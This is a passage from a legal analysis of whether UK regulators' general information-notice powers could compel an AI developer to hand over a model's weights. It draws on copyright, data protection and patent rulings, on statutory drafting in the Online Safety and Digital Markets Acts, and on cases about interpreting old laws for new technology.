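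If the figure holds for larger models, which the team did not establish, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3.1 70B could store about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained that model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, which is nearly 2,000 times as much. Even if the text were heavily compressed, the weights could not hold most of it word for word. A large language model is therefore mostly like the courier's five-trip file, though parts of it are like the two-trip file.

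### Copyright: Getty Images and GEMA

Two courts ruled on what weights contain within a week of each other in November 2025, and their conclusions look contradictory at first.

The High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Getty, which licenses photographs, complained that Stability had trained the model on millions of them. Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim concerned imports. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, importing an "article" that is an "infringing copy" can be unlawful, and an article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article.

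Stability replied that an article has to be a physical object. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, reasoning that "article" is a generic word that takes its meaning from its context, and that the surrounding sections cover the storage of works "in any medium by electronic means". Cloud storage did not exist in 1988, but she applied the always-speaking rule and held that an electronic copy stored in the cloud could be an article. She also found that downloading a model's weights in the UK would count as importing the model, whereas a person who uses a model hosted abroad receives no copy.

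A regulator can cite this part of the ruling as an example of a court applying an old, general word to a set of weights. The ruling doesn't settle how to read a power to compel disclosure, because the judge relied on the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners, and a disclosure power has a different purpose.

Getty still lost the point, because an infringing copy has to be a copy, and the judge held that the weights had never stored a copy of Getty's pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Professor Brox, an expert, explained that such a model learns the statistics of patterns linked to the concepts in its training captions. The weights of the early versions were 3.44 gigabytes, while one of the datasets used to train them was about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times larger. The experts agreed that a model like this can memorise individual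 pictures, usually when the training data contain duplicates. But Getty offered no evidence that the model had memorised any of its pictures, and it did not argue that the weights contained reproductions of them.

A developer served with a notice might quote that sentence to show that weights record nothing, but it concerns copies of pictures. Elsewhere in the judgment, the judge's reasoning suggests that weights do record information. To decide when the "making" of an article takes place, she separated training, "the process of creation of information", from the production of the resulting model, which she called the "intangible record of that information". She did so in accepting an argument from Stability, which had also called its models "intangible or abstract information" when arguing that they were not articles.

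The judge also considered the Getty watermarks that sometimes appeared on images produced by Stable Diffusion. She said that the watermarks could not have appeared unless the training data had included watermarked pictures. So she inferred a fact about the training data from what the weights produced, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the weights record nothing about it.

The judge was not ruling on what "information" means in a notice power. She had no reason to consider such a statute when she chose the word, and a developer would say that she used it loosely.

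Her decision on copies may not last either. In December 2025, in a further High Court ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she let Getty appeal on every ground it proposed, because the question was new and reasonable lawyers could differ over it. The appeal was due to be heard in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argued at trial that copying during training is enough, whatever the finished weights contain. If the Court of Appeal agreed, it could leave the judge's account of the contents as it stands.

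The evidence in Munich was quite different. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. According to Hogan Lovells, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models and ordered OpenAI to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage that describes the probabilities of the memorised tokens as "often close to 100%", the same sort of evidence that Cooper and colleagues collected.

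The court in *GEMA v OpenAI* thought it made no difference that OpenAI's model did not store the lyrics as text. CMS reports that the works existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, but it was enough that the model could render them recognisably. On this reasoning, the infringement did not depend on anyone asking for a song. Fixing the lyrics in the model was already a reproduction, and giving them to a user was a further one, according to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025).

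German copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The Munich Regional Court applied it to the copying needed to assemble training data but not to training the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). OpenAI announced an appeal, and the judgment was not yet final when Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI* appeared.

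The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the English judge was not shown any picture that the model had memorised, whereas the Munich judges had evidence that the model reproduced song lyrics when prompted. If a claimant in London proved memorisation, as GEMA did in Munich, the 1988 Act's reference to storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" might well cover it, though no English court has said so.

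If weights contain a copy of a song, they record information, since the words of a song are information. So GEMA supports the regulator directly if it survives the appeal, although it binds no British court. Weights that contain no copies, as in Getty, may still record information, just as the courier's file records delivery times without containing any. A developer therefore can't show that its weights record no information just by showing that they contain no copies.

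### Data protection: is there anyone in the weights?

Data protection authorities have asked the narrower question of whether a model contains personal data. Section 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual", so an authority that finds personal data in a set of weights has to accept that the weights contain information. Weights without personal data may still contain information that identifies nobody.

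The Hamburg data protection commissioner's 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, argues that a large language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one is not "processing" under European data protection law. Training breaks text into fragments and adjusts weights that represent how the fragments relate to one another. In the commissioner's view, what remains lacks the link to a particular person that the law requires, even if a special attack can sometimes extract a training passage. People's rights to see or correct their data would then apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model.

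The paper predates the extraction experiments on books, which make its technical argument harder to defend. If a model can predict the next fragment of a novel with near certainty for page after page, breaking text into fragments doesn't destroy its content. The same reasoning applies to a name, an address or a diagnosis, which are also sequences of fragments. Extraction is still much rarer for obscure passages than for famous ones, which suggests that personal details that appeared online only once are less likely to be extracted.

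In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024*. It said a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information from the training data may remain absorbed in the parameters even though it no longer looks like the original records. A developer who claims a model is anonymous must show that the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through ordinary queries are both insignificant, taking account of all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The test is applied model by model.

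The UK Information Commissioner, who is not bound by either document, also looks at particular kinds of model in the *Guidance on AI and data protection*. Some contain training data by design. The guidance's example is the support vector machine, an older classification method that keeps some training examples in the finished model. Others aren't designed to keep any, but an attacker may be able to recover details about people in the training data. The guidance doesn't place all large language models in one group.

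A trained model can be a record. A support vector machine, for example, contains some of its training examples. If those examples were customer files, a regulator could surely demand the ones in the model. Model M's weights are a less obvious case, but they differ from the support vector machine only in degree and in how much work it takes to extract the information.

The Hamburg paper would be the developer's best authority if the Commissioner served the Model M notice to look for memorised medical records. But the paper is about identifiable people, so it doesn't help a developer who claims that the weights contain no information at all. Accepting its conclusion would also prevent the Commissioner from inspecting the weights to check it, which a judge would probably dislike.

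### Patents: are the weights a program?

The Supreme Court has come closest to classifying a neural network, in a patent case that did not involve notices. British and European law does not allow patents for "programs for computers" as such. Emotional Perception AI wanted to patent a system that uses a neural network to recommend music and other media files that produce a similar emotional response, so it had an interest in showing that its network was not a program. The Intellectual Property Office refused the patent, the High Court overturned that decision, and the Court of Appeal reinstated the refusal in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks -v- Emotional Perception AI* (2024). At that stage the Court of Appeal judges treated the weights and biases (extra numbers that a network adds at each step) as instructions to a machine, according to Bird & Bird's *UK Supreme Court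 broadens the circumstances in which computer programs and AI-related* (2026).

The company argued that even a network running on an ordinary computer contains no program, because a computer generates the weights and biases (SCC Online, *Inside Landmark UK Supreme Court Ruling*). This resembles the developer's argument about documents, that nobody composed the numbers.

In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that a neural network is not a computer program. The court defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. A neural network meets this definition because it takes in numbers, applies weights, biases and other operations layer by layer, and outputs numbers. IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026) adds that a network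 whose weights are permanently frozen is still a program, and that the law has no reason to distinguish instructions created by a computer from those written by a person. The company still won its appeal, because the court abandoned the test that British courts had used since 2006 and held that using any computer hardware is enough to get past the patent exclusion for computer programs. The court sent the application back to the Intellectual Property Office to decide the remaining questions.

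So a developer can now say, on the Supreme Court's authority, that Model M is a program, but it can say this less firmly of the weights file alone, because the court ruled on the network as a whole. Solicitors Journal's *UK Supreme Court overturns Aerotel in Emotional Perception AI patent case* explains that the network's layout, activation functions (fixed rules that transform the numbers between layers), weights and biases together instruct the machine. The configuration file and the inference code supply the layout and the activation functions, while the weights file holds the numbers that fill in the layout. On its own, the weights file is more like a very large table that a program consults.

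The Court of Appeal's reasoning went further towards treating the weights themselves as the program, but the Supreme Court did not adopt all of it. 8 New Square's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), written by the chambers whose barristers acted for the company, says that the justices disagreed with the lower court's "expansive reasoning". A regulator could therefore argue that a notice for the weights alone is a notice for data. Relying on that argument would be risky, because most judges would see that a trillion weights make up most of any neural network.

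### Can a program also be a record?

If the court accepted that the weights file is a program, or most of one, the developer would argue that a power over documents covers only records that give people information, and that the file falls outside it because a program's function is to make a machine do things.

Many ordinary documents both record information and give instructions. A letter telling a bank to pay a supplier £5,000 is an instruction, and it is also the sort of document that a competition or tax investigator collects. A spreadsheet contains both figures and formulas. Player piano rolls are a closer comparison to weights. For some rolls, a machine marked the paper while a pianist played, and the finished holes made another piano repeat the performance. Such a roll instructs a machine, no person composed its pattern of holes, and few people could read it by eye, but it would be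 strange to deny that it records the performance.

In copyright law, Parliament has assumed for decades that a program can be recorded. Section 3 of the 1988 Act counts a computer program as a literary work, and a literary work has no copyright until it is "recorded", "in writing or otherwise". This doesn't quite prove that a program is recorded *information*, but it comes close, because a reader can learn the instructions themselves. For example, an investigator who reads a company's pricing software can find out how it sets prices.

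The Patents Act 1977 lists programs for computers and "the presentation of information" separately among the things that cannot be patented. A developer could argue from this that a program is not information, because Parliament would otherwise not have needed both items. But presenting information means arranging or displaying it, as a chart or a road sign does, and the items in the list can overlap.

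The definitions in the notice powers matter more than either of these Acts. None of the definitions of "document" in the competition, financial services or tax statutes makes an exception for information that a computer can execute, so "information recorded in any form" is still covered if someone finds a way to run it. To win on this ground, the developer would have to persuade a judge to add the exception.

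A less familiar objection is that the information in weights may not be "recorded". A scientist can extract information about past rainfall from a tree's rings, but nobody would call the tree a document. Perhaps weights are similar. Training leaves traces in them, and a researcher can recover some of what caused those traces, but that doesn't mean anyone recorded it.

The comparison with tree rings is a better argument than the one from programs, though it probably fails on the facts. A tree doesn't grow rings so that anyone can use the information later, but a developer trains a model so that it will retain what is useful in the training data, and saves the checkpoint so as not to lose it. That is close to what people ordinarily mean by recording. The comparison is stronger for things the developer never wanted the model to keep, such as a stranger's medical history, but even there the law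 does not seem to require an intention to record each item. A security camera, for example, records people whom its operator had no specific intention of recording.

A court that followed this reasoning would hold that Model M's weights record information, even if it found no copied work in them. That would be a new ruling, because the judges in these copyright and patent cases were interpreting other statutes. Calling the weights a program would then matter mainly for the argument from *Huddleston*. If an authority wanted to run Model M rather than search its weights, the developer could cite the Supreme Court to show that the authority was asking for a working program, and argue that a power to gather information was never meant for obtaining one.

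## What has Parliament written when it wanted more than records?

Whether a power to gather information covers a working program depends partly on drafting. In several Acts since 2018, Parliament has let regulators order tests, watch systems run and inspect equipment as well as ask for records, and in a few places it has named code, algorithms or software. A developer that received the Model M notice could argue that these provisions would have been unnecessary if "information" already covered a working model.

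Lawyers call this reasoning *expressio unius*, short for a Latin maxim meaning that mentioning one thing excludes others. For example, a sign that allows cars and motorcycles to park implies that lorries may not. Courts use the maxim as a guide and often decline to follow it, because a drafter can have other reasons for mentioning something, such as removing a doubt. How much it proves about weights depends on the wording of each Act.

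### Watching an algorithm run

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom the power to require "any information". Under subsection (2), this includes requiring a person to "obtain or generate information". Under subsection (3), it "also includes" requiring certain companies to let an authorised person "view remotely", in real time, information showing "the operation of systems, processes or features, including functionalities and algorithms" and information a service generates during a test or demonstration. Subsection (4) requires Ofcom to use the whole power proportionately.

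Because subsection (2) includes the word "generate", Ofcom could require the developer to put a set of questions to Model M and send back the answers. A demand for existing records wouldn't cover answers the model has never given.

Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) describes how a test would work. Ofcom would set the terms, normally after discussing a draft notice with the company. It might supply the test data or tell the company how to compile it from its own service. The company's staff would run the test, on a separate test server if they had one, and would usually send back totals, averages or percentages.

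Ofcom expects that it will generally be able to watch a test live through screen sharing on a video call. Its officials could not control the service or alter any part of it, a limit also set out in the Act's explanatory notes. They might record the session if they thought it necessary and proportionate, and the notice would probably require written results as well. The company would get at least seven days' warning, and Ofcom plans to use live viewing mainly for serious or complex cases.

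The system never leaves the company, and a developer would say that Parliament designed the process that way. Subsection (3) gives this argument some support. It lets Ofcom view information that demonstrates "the operation of" an algorithm, a phrase that separates the algorithm from the information about it.

The developer could also rely on the difference in who can receive each kind of demand. Ofcom can send an ordinary information notice to almost anyone who appears to have information it needs. It can require live viewing only from companies that run regulated services and from certain businesses that support those services or control access to them, such as payment providers and app stores. Suppose Ofcom is researching how people might use frontier models to produce illegal content, and Model M's developer is not one of those businesses. Ofcom could not require live viewing from the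 developer, but if weights are "information", it could require a complete copy of the model, and the Act sets no minimum notice period for that.

It is hard to believe that Parliament meant to limit demands for live viewing but not demands for a copy. The regulator would answer that Parliament had reason to do so, because live viewing makes a company's staff arrange and carry out a demonstration, while a demand for a file only makes them copy it. That explains the difference in the text, but a copy of a frontier model is worth far more to its developer than an hour of an engineer's time. The regulator would do better to cite the proportionality rule in subsection (4), which applies to every notice and would probably defeat most demands for a copy from a company with so little connection to online safety regulation.

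Section 100 also contains good evidence against the idea that Parliament always names what it wants. It never directly states that Ofcom may order a test. Subsection (3) refers to a test "of a kind required by a notice under subsection (1)", as though the power already existed. Ofcom acknowledges this in a footnote and infers its power to order tests from that phrase. So Parliament seems to have assumed that a power to require information, including information the company must generate, was enough to let Ofcom make a company run experiments on its algorithms. The government has described subsection (3) as clarifying the power that subsection (1) gives Ofcom.

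If general words can require a live experiment, the objection that they cover only paperwork is much weaker. But Ofcom needed the phrase in subsection (3) for its inference, and section 100 has no similar phrase about copies of a system.

Other parts of the Act cover copying and seizure. When a company produces a document in response to a notice, Ofcom can copy it. In an audit, Ofcom can ask for a copy, "in such form as may be requested", of the documents and information its officials have seen, but it can only inspect equipment. Ofcom says that, with a warrant, its officials can seize documents and equipment and keep them for as long as Ofcom thinks necessary. The equipment could include a server with Model M on it.

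To get that warrant, Ofcom would have to satisfy a justice of the peace that the company was using the premises for a regulated service, that there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and that relevant material was on the premises. It would also have to show that a further condition applied, such as an earlier refusal of entry or a risk that someone would destroy evidence. The seizure power shows that Parliament wanted a way to deal with companies that refuse or hide things, but it is weak evidence of what a company must hand over when asked. A developer could argue that Parliament chose this procedure for taking a system away, but the same warrant covers documents, and nobody thinks Ofcom needs a warrant to obtain a document.

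### Code and algorithms as "information"

Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the CMA power to require information. Section 118 defines "information", for the whole of the digital markets part of the Act, as including information in the form of a document, "information in any other form", and "data, code, algorithms, estimates, forecasts, returns and explanations". This definition answers most of the argument that the CMA is entitled only to be told about Model M, not to receive it.

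The list includes neither "weights" nor "model", so a developer could still argue that Parliament has not named model weights. It would then have to explain why a file of trained numbers is not data. It could no longer argue that something stops being information because a computer can execute it, since the list includes code. The Supreme Court's ruling that a neural network is a computer program, which helps a developer elsewhere, would count against it here.

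The government's explanatory notes to the Act, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, go further, describing "information" as a word to understand "in the widest possible sense". Under the notes, a company asked by the CMA for something in visible and legible form might have to provide "datasets or code in a usable format". On that view, a legible copy need not be something a person can read on a page, which answers the developer's complaint about two billion pages of decimals. The word "usable" also weakens the argument from *Huddleston* that someone who wants to run a thing is not asking for information, since the obvious use of code is to run it. Government departments write these notes and Parliament does not vote on them, so a judge would treat them as a guide to context with less authority than the definition itself.

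The rest of the Act would work badly if weights fell outside the definition of information, so a judge would be reluctant to exclude them. Section 69(4) lets the CMA make a company keep information that it would not otherwise keep, and section 80 forbids a company that suspects a relevant investigation from destroying relevant information without a reasonable excuse. If weights are information, the CMA can tell a developer to preserve the checkpoints of a model under investigation. Otherwise, the developer could delete the version that had steered shoppers towards its own group's products and keep only the corrected one.

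Unlike the Online Safety Act, section 69 explicitly mentions tests, but it includes them as a way of producing information rather than as a separate kind of power. Subsection (4)(b) lets the CMA require a person to "obtain or generate information". Under subsection (5), a notice can, for that purpose, require the person to "perform a specified demonstration or test" or to "vary their usual conduct" towards users. *Commentary on provisions of Act* gives the example of a company that has to run trials of its algorithms and report the outcomes, with the CMA choosing the input data and other settings. It also describes the list in subsection (4) as "non-exhaustive", which makes it difficult to argue that the power excludes whatever the list omits.

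The CMA could write a few thousand shopping questions for Model M, tell the developer to put each one to the model several times with the brand names swapped, and require a table of which products the model recommended. It could get good evidence of steering this way without receiving any weights.

The developer's best provision in this Act is section 71, which lets the CMA "access business premises, equipment, services, information or individuals". Because the list names services and information separately, the developer could argue that a running model is a service and that Parliament did not regard it as information. The CMA can use this power only on a company that it has designated for special regulation or is investigating for a breach, and only after that company has failed to comply with an information notice or to help an expert prepare a report for the CMA. Even then, officials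 may only supervise the company's work on the information, watch how it treats its users, or observe a test. *Commentary on provisions of Act* gives an example in which the company's own engineers are present while the CMA supervises.

It seems strange that the CMA could demand a whole system at the start if it must wait for a company to default before its officials may watch that system run. The CMA could answer that the two powers have different purposes. Section 71 lets it check on a company that it no longer trusts to answer accurately, and a copy of a model would not show whether the live service behaves as the company claims. This answer is fairly convincing for a search engine or an app store, where much depends on what happens on the company's own servers, but less convincing for a model, which behaves in much the same way on any hardware. Still, section 118 expressly counts code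 and algorithms as information, and it would be difficult to use a list in section 71 to exclude them.

Under the same list, how a model is classified matters when it is kept abroad. The CMA cannot use section 71 to gain access to equipment outside the United Kingdom, but it can use it to gain access to information and services "whether stored or provided within or outside" the country. It could not demand access to servers in Virginia, but it could demand access to a model on them if the model counts as a service or as information.

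Under section 75, officers with a warrant can "operate any equipment found on the premises for the purpose of producing information" and can keep what they obtain for three months. Section 69 has no time limit, so the CMA could keep a copy of Model M indefinitely under a notice that no judge had approved, but for only three months under a warrant. This looks odd, although Parliament may have set the three-month limit with original records in mind, which a business needs back.

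Section 118 is weak evidence that Ofcom's 2023 power excludes code and algorithms. A developer facing Ofcom could argue for that reading because Parliament wrote in 2023 that "information" includes documents, and in 2024, for a different regulator, that it includes code and algorithms as well. But a later Act is poor evidence of what an earlier one meant, especially when the two set up different schemes, and the 2023 power already extends to "any information" in "any form". Competition statutes also often list examples, and the 2024 list looks like an updated version of the one in the Competition Act 1998.

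### Equipment and "other material"

Two years before the Online Safety Act, Parliament gave the same regulator a power to order tests and drafted it quite differently. Section 6 of the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets Ofcom serve an "assessment notice" on a telecoms provider to check whether it is meeting its security duties. The notice can require the provider to "carry out specified tests" or arrange for someone else to do so. It can also require the provider to direct officials to documents and to "equipment or other material", and to help them view information on the provider's machines. The same section extended Ofcom's existing power to demand information to cover these assessments.

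In 2021 Parliament treated tests and demands for information as separate powers, but in 2023 it treated tests as something a demand for information could include. Both Acts gave powers to the same regulator, over companies whose systems it could not otherwise see into. It is hard to infer from these Acts that Parliament names tests whenever it wants them, and harder to infer any rule about models, which neither Act mentions.

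The 2021 list closely follows section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets the Information Commissioner serve assessment notices on organisations that handle personal data. Under these notices, the Commissioner can enter premises, inspect documents, information, equipment and other material, and "observe the processing of personal data that takes place on the premises". The Commissioner could therefore watch the developer run Model M on prompts that contain personal data, because that is processing.

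Under both lists, officials may inspect documents, information, equipment and material, but may ask for copies only of the documents and information. A developer would therefore prefer weights to count as "other material", because officials could then inspect Model M's files on the premises but could not ask for copies.

A weights file doesn't fit very well under "equipment or other material", because "other" suggests things of the same general sort as equipment, such as cables, components or storage media. A file on a server fits more naturally with information that is "capable of being viewed using equipment on the premises", the phrase both Acts use for what officials can see on a screen. If so, the lists slightly favour the regulator, because they put a weights file among the things officials can copy. They do not prove that the numbers in the file are information, since an official can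 also open and view a file of random bytes.

Section 146 also mentioned documents when the section on information notices, a few sections earlier in the same Act, did not. Before 2025, a developer could have argued *expressio unius* from that difference, but the government called the amendment that removed it a clarification. Comparing neighbouring sections is usually more reliable than comparing different Acts, but even then a difference can be an accident of drafting.

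### Software as an asset

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 refers to software unusually directly, though it gives no one a power to demand it by notice. The Act lets ministers examine and block deals that threaten national security, and section 7 lists the assets whose sale or transfer they can review. Besides land and physical goods, these include "ideas, information or techniques which have industrial, commercial or other economic value". The section's examples include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software.

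A developer could cite this as Parliament naming software because it meant software, but software appears there as an example of "ideas, information or techniques". It must therefore be at least one of the three, and stored code is at least as close to information as it is to an idea. The developer could reply that software is listed as a technique, and that Parliament added "techniques" because "information" would have been too narrow. The section does not specify which example belongs to which word. A file of weights resembles a database in some ways and a technique in others, so the wording of the list gives the developer little support.

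The purpose of the Act is more helpful to the developer. Acquiring a right to use one of these assets, or to direct how someone else uses it, can trigger a national security review. Parliament evidently thought that transfers of valuable software could be serious enough to need a minister's attention. A developer could fairly question whether the same Parliament would have let a regulator obtain a frontier model through the ordinary procedure for requesting sales figures. The Act concerns private deals, not handovers to a British regulator, but the comparison gives a judge a reason to hesitate before assuming that Parliament would have had no objection.

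### What the additional words can prove

Most of these additions oblige a company to run a test, generate an answer, share a screen or keep something it would have deleted. An ordinary demand for records does not obviously require any of that, so a careful drafter had good reason to spell it out. Requiring a company to copy a file it already holds needs no such wording. The additions therefore do not imply that such a file is not a document.

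Provisions that list categories are more relevant, because they could show that Parliament treats models as something other than information. The categories it has used are equipment, services, other material, and assets such as software. A stored weights file is not equipment, and it is not a service until someone runs it for somebody else. "Other material" probably means physical things, and the investment Act puts software in a category that includes information. None of these lists clearly excludes weights from "information", and the digital markets definition comes close to including them.

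The developer has a better argument from the conditions attached to the express powers, which would mean little if a regulator could avoid them by demanding the system and running its own tests. Ofcom can demand to watch a test only from certain companies, and must give seven days' notice. The CMA can supervise a test only after a default. A telecoms provider that appeals against an assessment notice generally need not comply until the appeal is over, and Ofcom can order a test that risks causing damage only if the test imitates what a real attacker might do.

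For most systems, that danger is small. Ofcom would learn rather little from a copy of a social network's ranking code without the users, posts and live data that feed it, so it would still need to watch the real service. But for a frontier model, the weights, inference code and suitable hardware are nearly the whole system. With those, officials could put any question to Model M as often as they liked, without agreed terms for the test or the developer's engineers present. Parliament's conditions for testing would not apply, because the regulator would no longer need the developer to perform the test.

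A court that accepted this could hold that a general power to require information does not extend to a working model. Or it could accept that weights are information but decide that demanding them goes too far when the regulator could answer its question with a test. The second ruling is easier to reach under the Online Safety Act, because section 100(4) contains a proportionality rule and Ofcom has undertaken to look for the least intrusive method. Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has no such rule. It requires only that the CMA consider the information relevant to one of its digital markets functions, so a developer resisting a notice under that section would have to rely on limits in the general law.

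## Could general words be enough to compel the handover of a model?

Even if a judge accepts that Model M's weights are information in the ordinary sense, the developer could still win, because judges don't always give a word its full ordinary meaning. They read it in light of the whole Act and Parliament's purpose, and they are wary of any reading that overrides an important right Parliament did not mention. But they also try not to weaken a power merely because they find it harsh. The leading cases concern abortion, tax, prisons and computer hacking, so applying them to a trained model takes a good deal of inference.

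### Old words and new inventions

The always-speaking rule largely answers the objection that Parliament did not have trained language models in mind when it passed the Competition Act 1998. The rule helped the Court of Appeal to treat teletext pages as documents. In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (2023), Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows explained that judges generally apply a statute to later changes in technology, science and social attitudes, even if Parliament could not have foreseen them. The exception is a provision whose words, context and purpose tie it to the conditions of its own time.

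The Abortion Act 1967 made abortion lawful when a registered medical practitioner terminated the pregnancy. Doctors later adopted a method in which a nurse pumped fluid into the womb while the doctor was on call but not always in the room. In *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v Department of Health* (1981), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided by three to two that this was lawful because "termination" could cover a whole course of treatment under a doctor's control.

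*Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003) concerned a 1990 Act that regulated human embryos outside the body and defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists had since learned to create embryos by cell nuclear replacement, a cloning technique that involves no fertilisation. The House of Lords held that the Act still applied, because the phrase specified when an embryo began to count as one, not how it had to be created.

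Lord Wilberforce dissented in the abortion case, but later judges adopted his account of how far the rule goes. A court can apply an Act to new facts that belong to "the same genus of facts" as those Parliament legislated for, but should be much less willing to do so if the new subject is "different in kind or dimension". A judge can't ask what Parliament would have done if it had known about the new facts, so neither a regulator nor a developer can win by arguing about whether Parliament would have wanted officials to have the weights.

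Model M's files are stored electronic data, which regulators have demanded from companies for decades. But handing over these files means handing over the product itself, and a developer could fairly argue that this makes the demand different in dimension from earlier ones.

The UK charges no value added tax on newspapers, and News Corp, the publisher of The Times and The Sun, argued that this should have covered its digital editions from 2010 to 2016. It wanted more than £35 million back, according to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (2023). A tribunal had found the digital editions much the same as the printed ones, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company. The majority reasoned that in 1975, the date that mattered, a newspaper was a printed object that a reader could use without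 owning a device, whereas a digital edition was a service and so different in kind.

A developer could say that a record to read and a model to run differ in the same way as printed and digital newspapers. The comparison is weak, mainly because European law required the court to read tax exemptions strictly and barred the UK from extending the newspaper exemption after 1975. No such constraint applies to information notices. The court also counted the need for a device against digital newspapers, whereas several of the notice statutes expressly provide for records that people can't read without one.

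Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but doubted that there is any special rule for new technology. In his view, a judge should ask whether an invention falls within the statute's words, given their purpose, regardless of which came first. For example, whether a park's ban on vehicles covers skateboards does not depend on whether skateboards existed when the ban was made. *Applying Laws Across Time* (2024) also argues that "always speaking" is a label for at least four different principles. On Lord Leggatt's approach, a developer facing Ofcom or the CMA could not rely on the novelty of its product. It would have little novelty to claim under the Online Safety Act anyway, because ChatGPT was nearly a year old when Parliament passed it.

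Leggatt used Victorian cases about bicycles to show how much depends on a law's purpose. In 1879 a court held that a law against driving a "carriage" furiously covered a bicycle, because the law protected people on the road. A year later another court held that a cyclist did not have to pay a toll on a "carriage". Information notices exist to help regulators protect the public, which puts them closer to the first law. But purpose can't show by itself where "information" ends. The majority in *News Corp* pointed out that the purpose behind the newspaper exemption, promoting literacy and informed debate, would apply equally to a rolling news website that nobody would call a newspaper. Similarly, the purpose of helping the regulator to find things out would justify a demand for the developer's engineers and data centres.

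### Harsh powers that courts have upheld

On 13 July 1979, tax officers and police searched the homes of two businessmen and the offices of their companies. The warrants referred to a suspected tax fraud without specifying what it was or who had committed it. The Act let an officer seize "any things whatsoever" that he had reasonable cause to believe might be required as evidence, and the officers took away many documents.

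In *IRC v Rossminster* (1979), the House of Lords voted four to one to restore warrants that the Court of Appeal had quashed. Lord Wilberforce said that courts should supervise such powers jealously and settle any doubt in the citizen's favour, but should not obstruct an unpopular statute whose words are plain. Lord Diplock agreed that if the words are ambiguous, judges should choose the reading that restricts individual rights least, but he warned them not to look for ambiguity just because they disliked the policy.

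A regulator would cite *Rossminster* to show that severity is no defence. A case from 2000, *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners, Ex Parte Davis Frankel and Mead*, supports the same point. The judge called the tax authority's power to issue information notices "draconian and intrusive" but still upheld a notice that might put a substantial burden on a firm of solicitors.

But nobody in *Rossminster* doubted that business papers were "things". The parties disagreed about how much detail a warrant had to contain, whereas the developer of Model M disputes whether the power covers the item at all. On that question, Diplock's advice on ambiguity favours the developer. The tax power also had safeguards, which Wilberforce thought important. Two members of the Board of Inland Revenue had to approve each application, and a circuit judge had to be satisfied that there were grounds for suspicion.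 Most regulators can serve an information notice without asking a judge.

In a more recent dispute, Baroness Hallett, the chair of the official Covid-19 inquiry, served a notice requiring the Cabinet Office to hand over unredacted WhatsApp messages from the devices of Boris Johnson, the former Prime Minister, and one of his advisers, along with Johnson's diaries and 24 notebooks. Section 21 of the Inquiries Act 2005 covers documents that "relate to a matter in question at the inquiry". The Cabinet Office said that about a third of the messages were plainly irrelevant and that any notice bound to include them was unlawful.

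In *Cabinet Office v Chair of UK Covid 19 Inquiry* (2023), Lord Justice Dingemans and Mr Justice Garnham upheld the inquiry's notice. An inquiry has to follow leads, so it may make "informed but speculative" requests, which will bring in some irrelevant material. The holder can object that a demand is unreasonable. The chair then examines the disputed documents and returns any that are irrelevant. If the two still disagree, the High Court can decide. The Cabinet Office said it would not appeal, according to Mondaq's *Divisional Court rules in favour of Covid 19 Inquiry Chair on power*.

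Following this case, a developer would struggle to refuse a notice on the ground that most of what Model M has learned has nothing to do with the investigation. Likewise, the 2002 case about a hard disk allowed tax officers to take a whole computer that might hold evidence, including any irrelevant material on it, according to LCCSA's *R v Commissioners of Inland Revenue, ex parte H* (2002).

However, the court in the Covid case relied on the chair's ability to sort the documents and give some back. Nobody can sort weights that way, because the same numbers contribute to answers on unrelated subjects, so the regulator would get the whole model or none of it. The judges also stressed the freedom that public inquiries need. An inquiry can't rule on anyone's liability, whereas the CMA can fine the company it is investigating.

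Section 21 separately covers "any other thing", which an inquiry chair can demand for "inspection, examination or testing". If a stored file counts as a thing, the chair could demand Model M without showing that it was a document. The other information notices discussed so far contain no such words.

### The principle of legality

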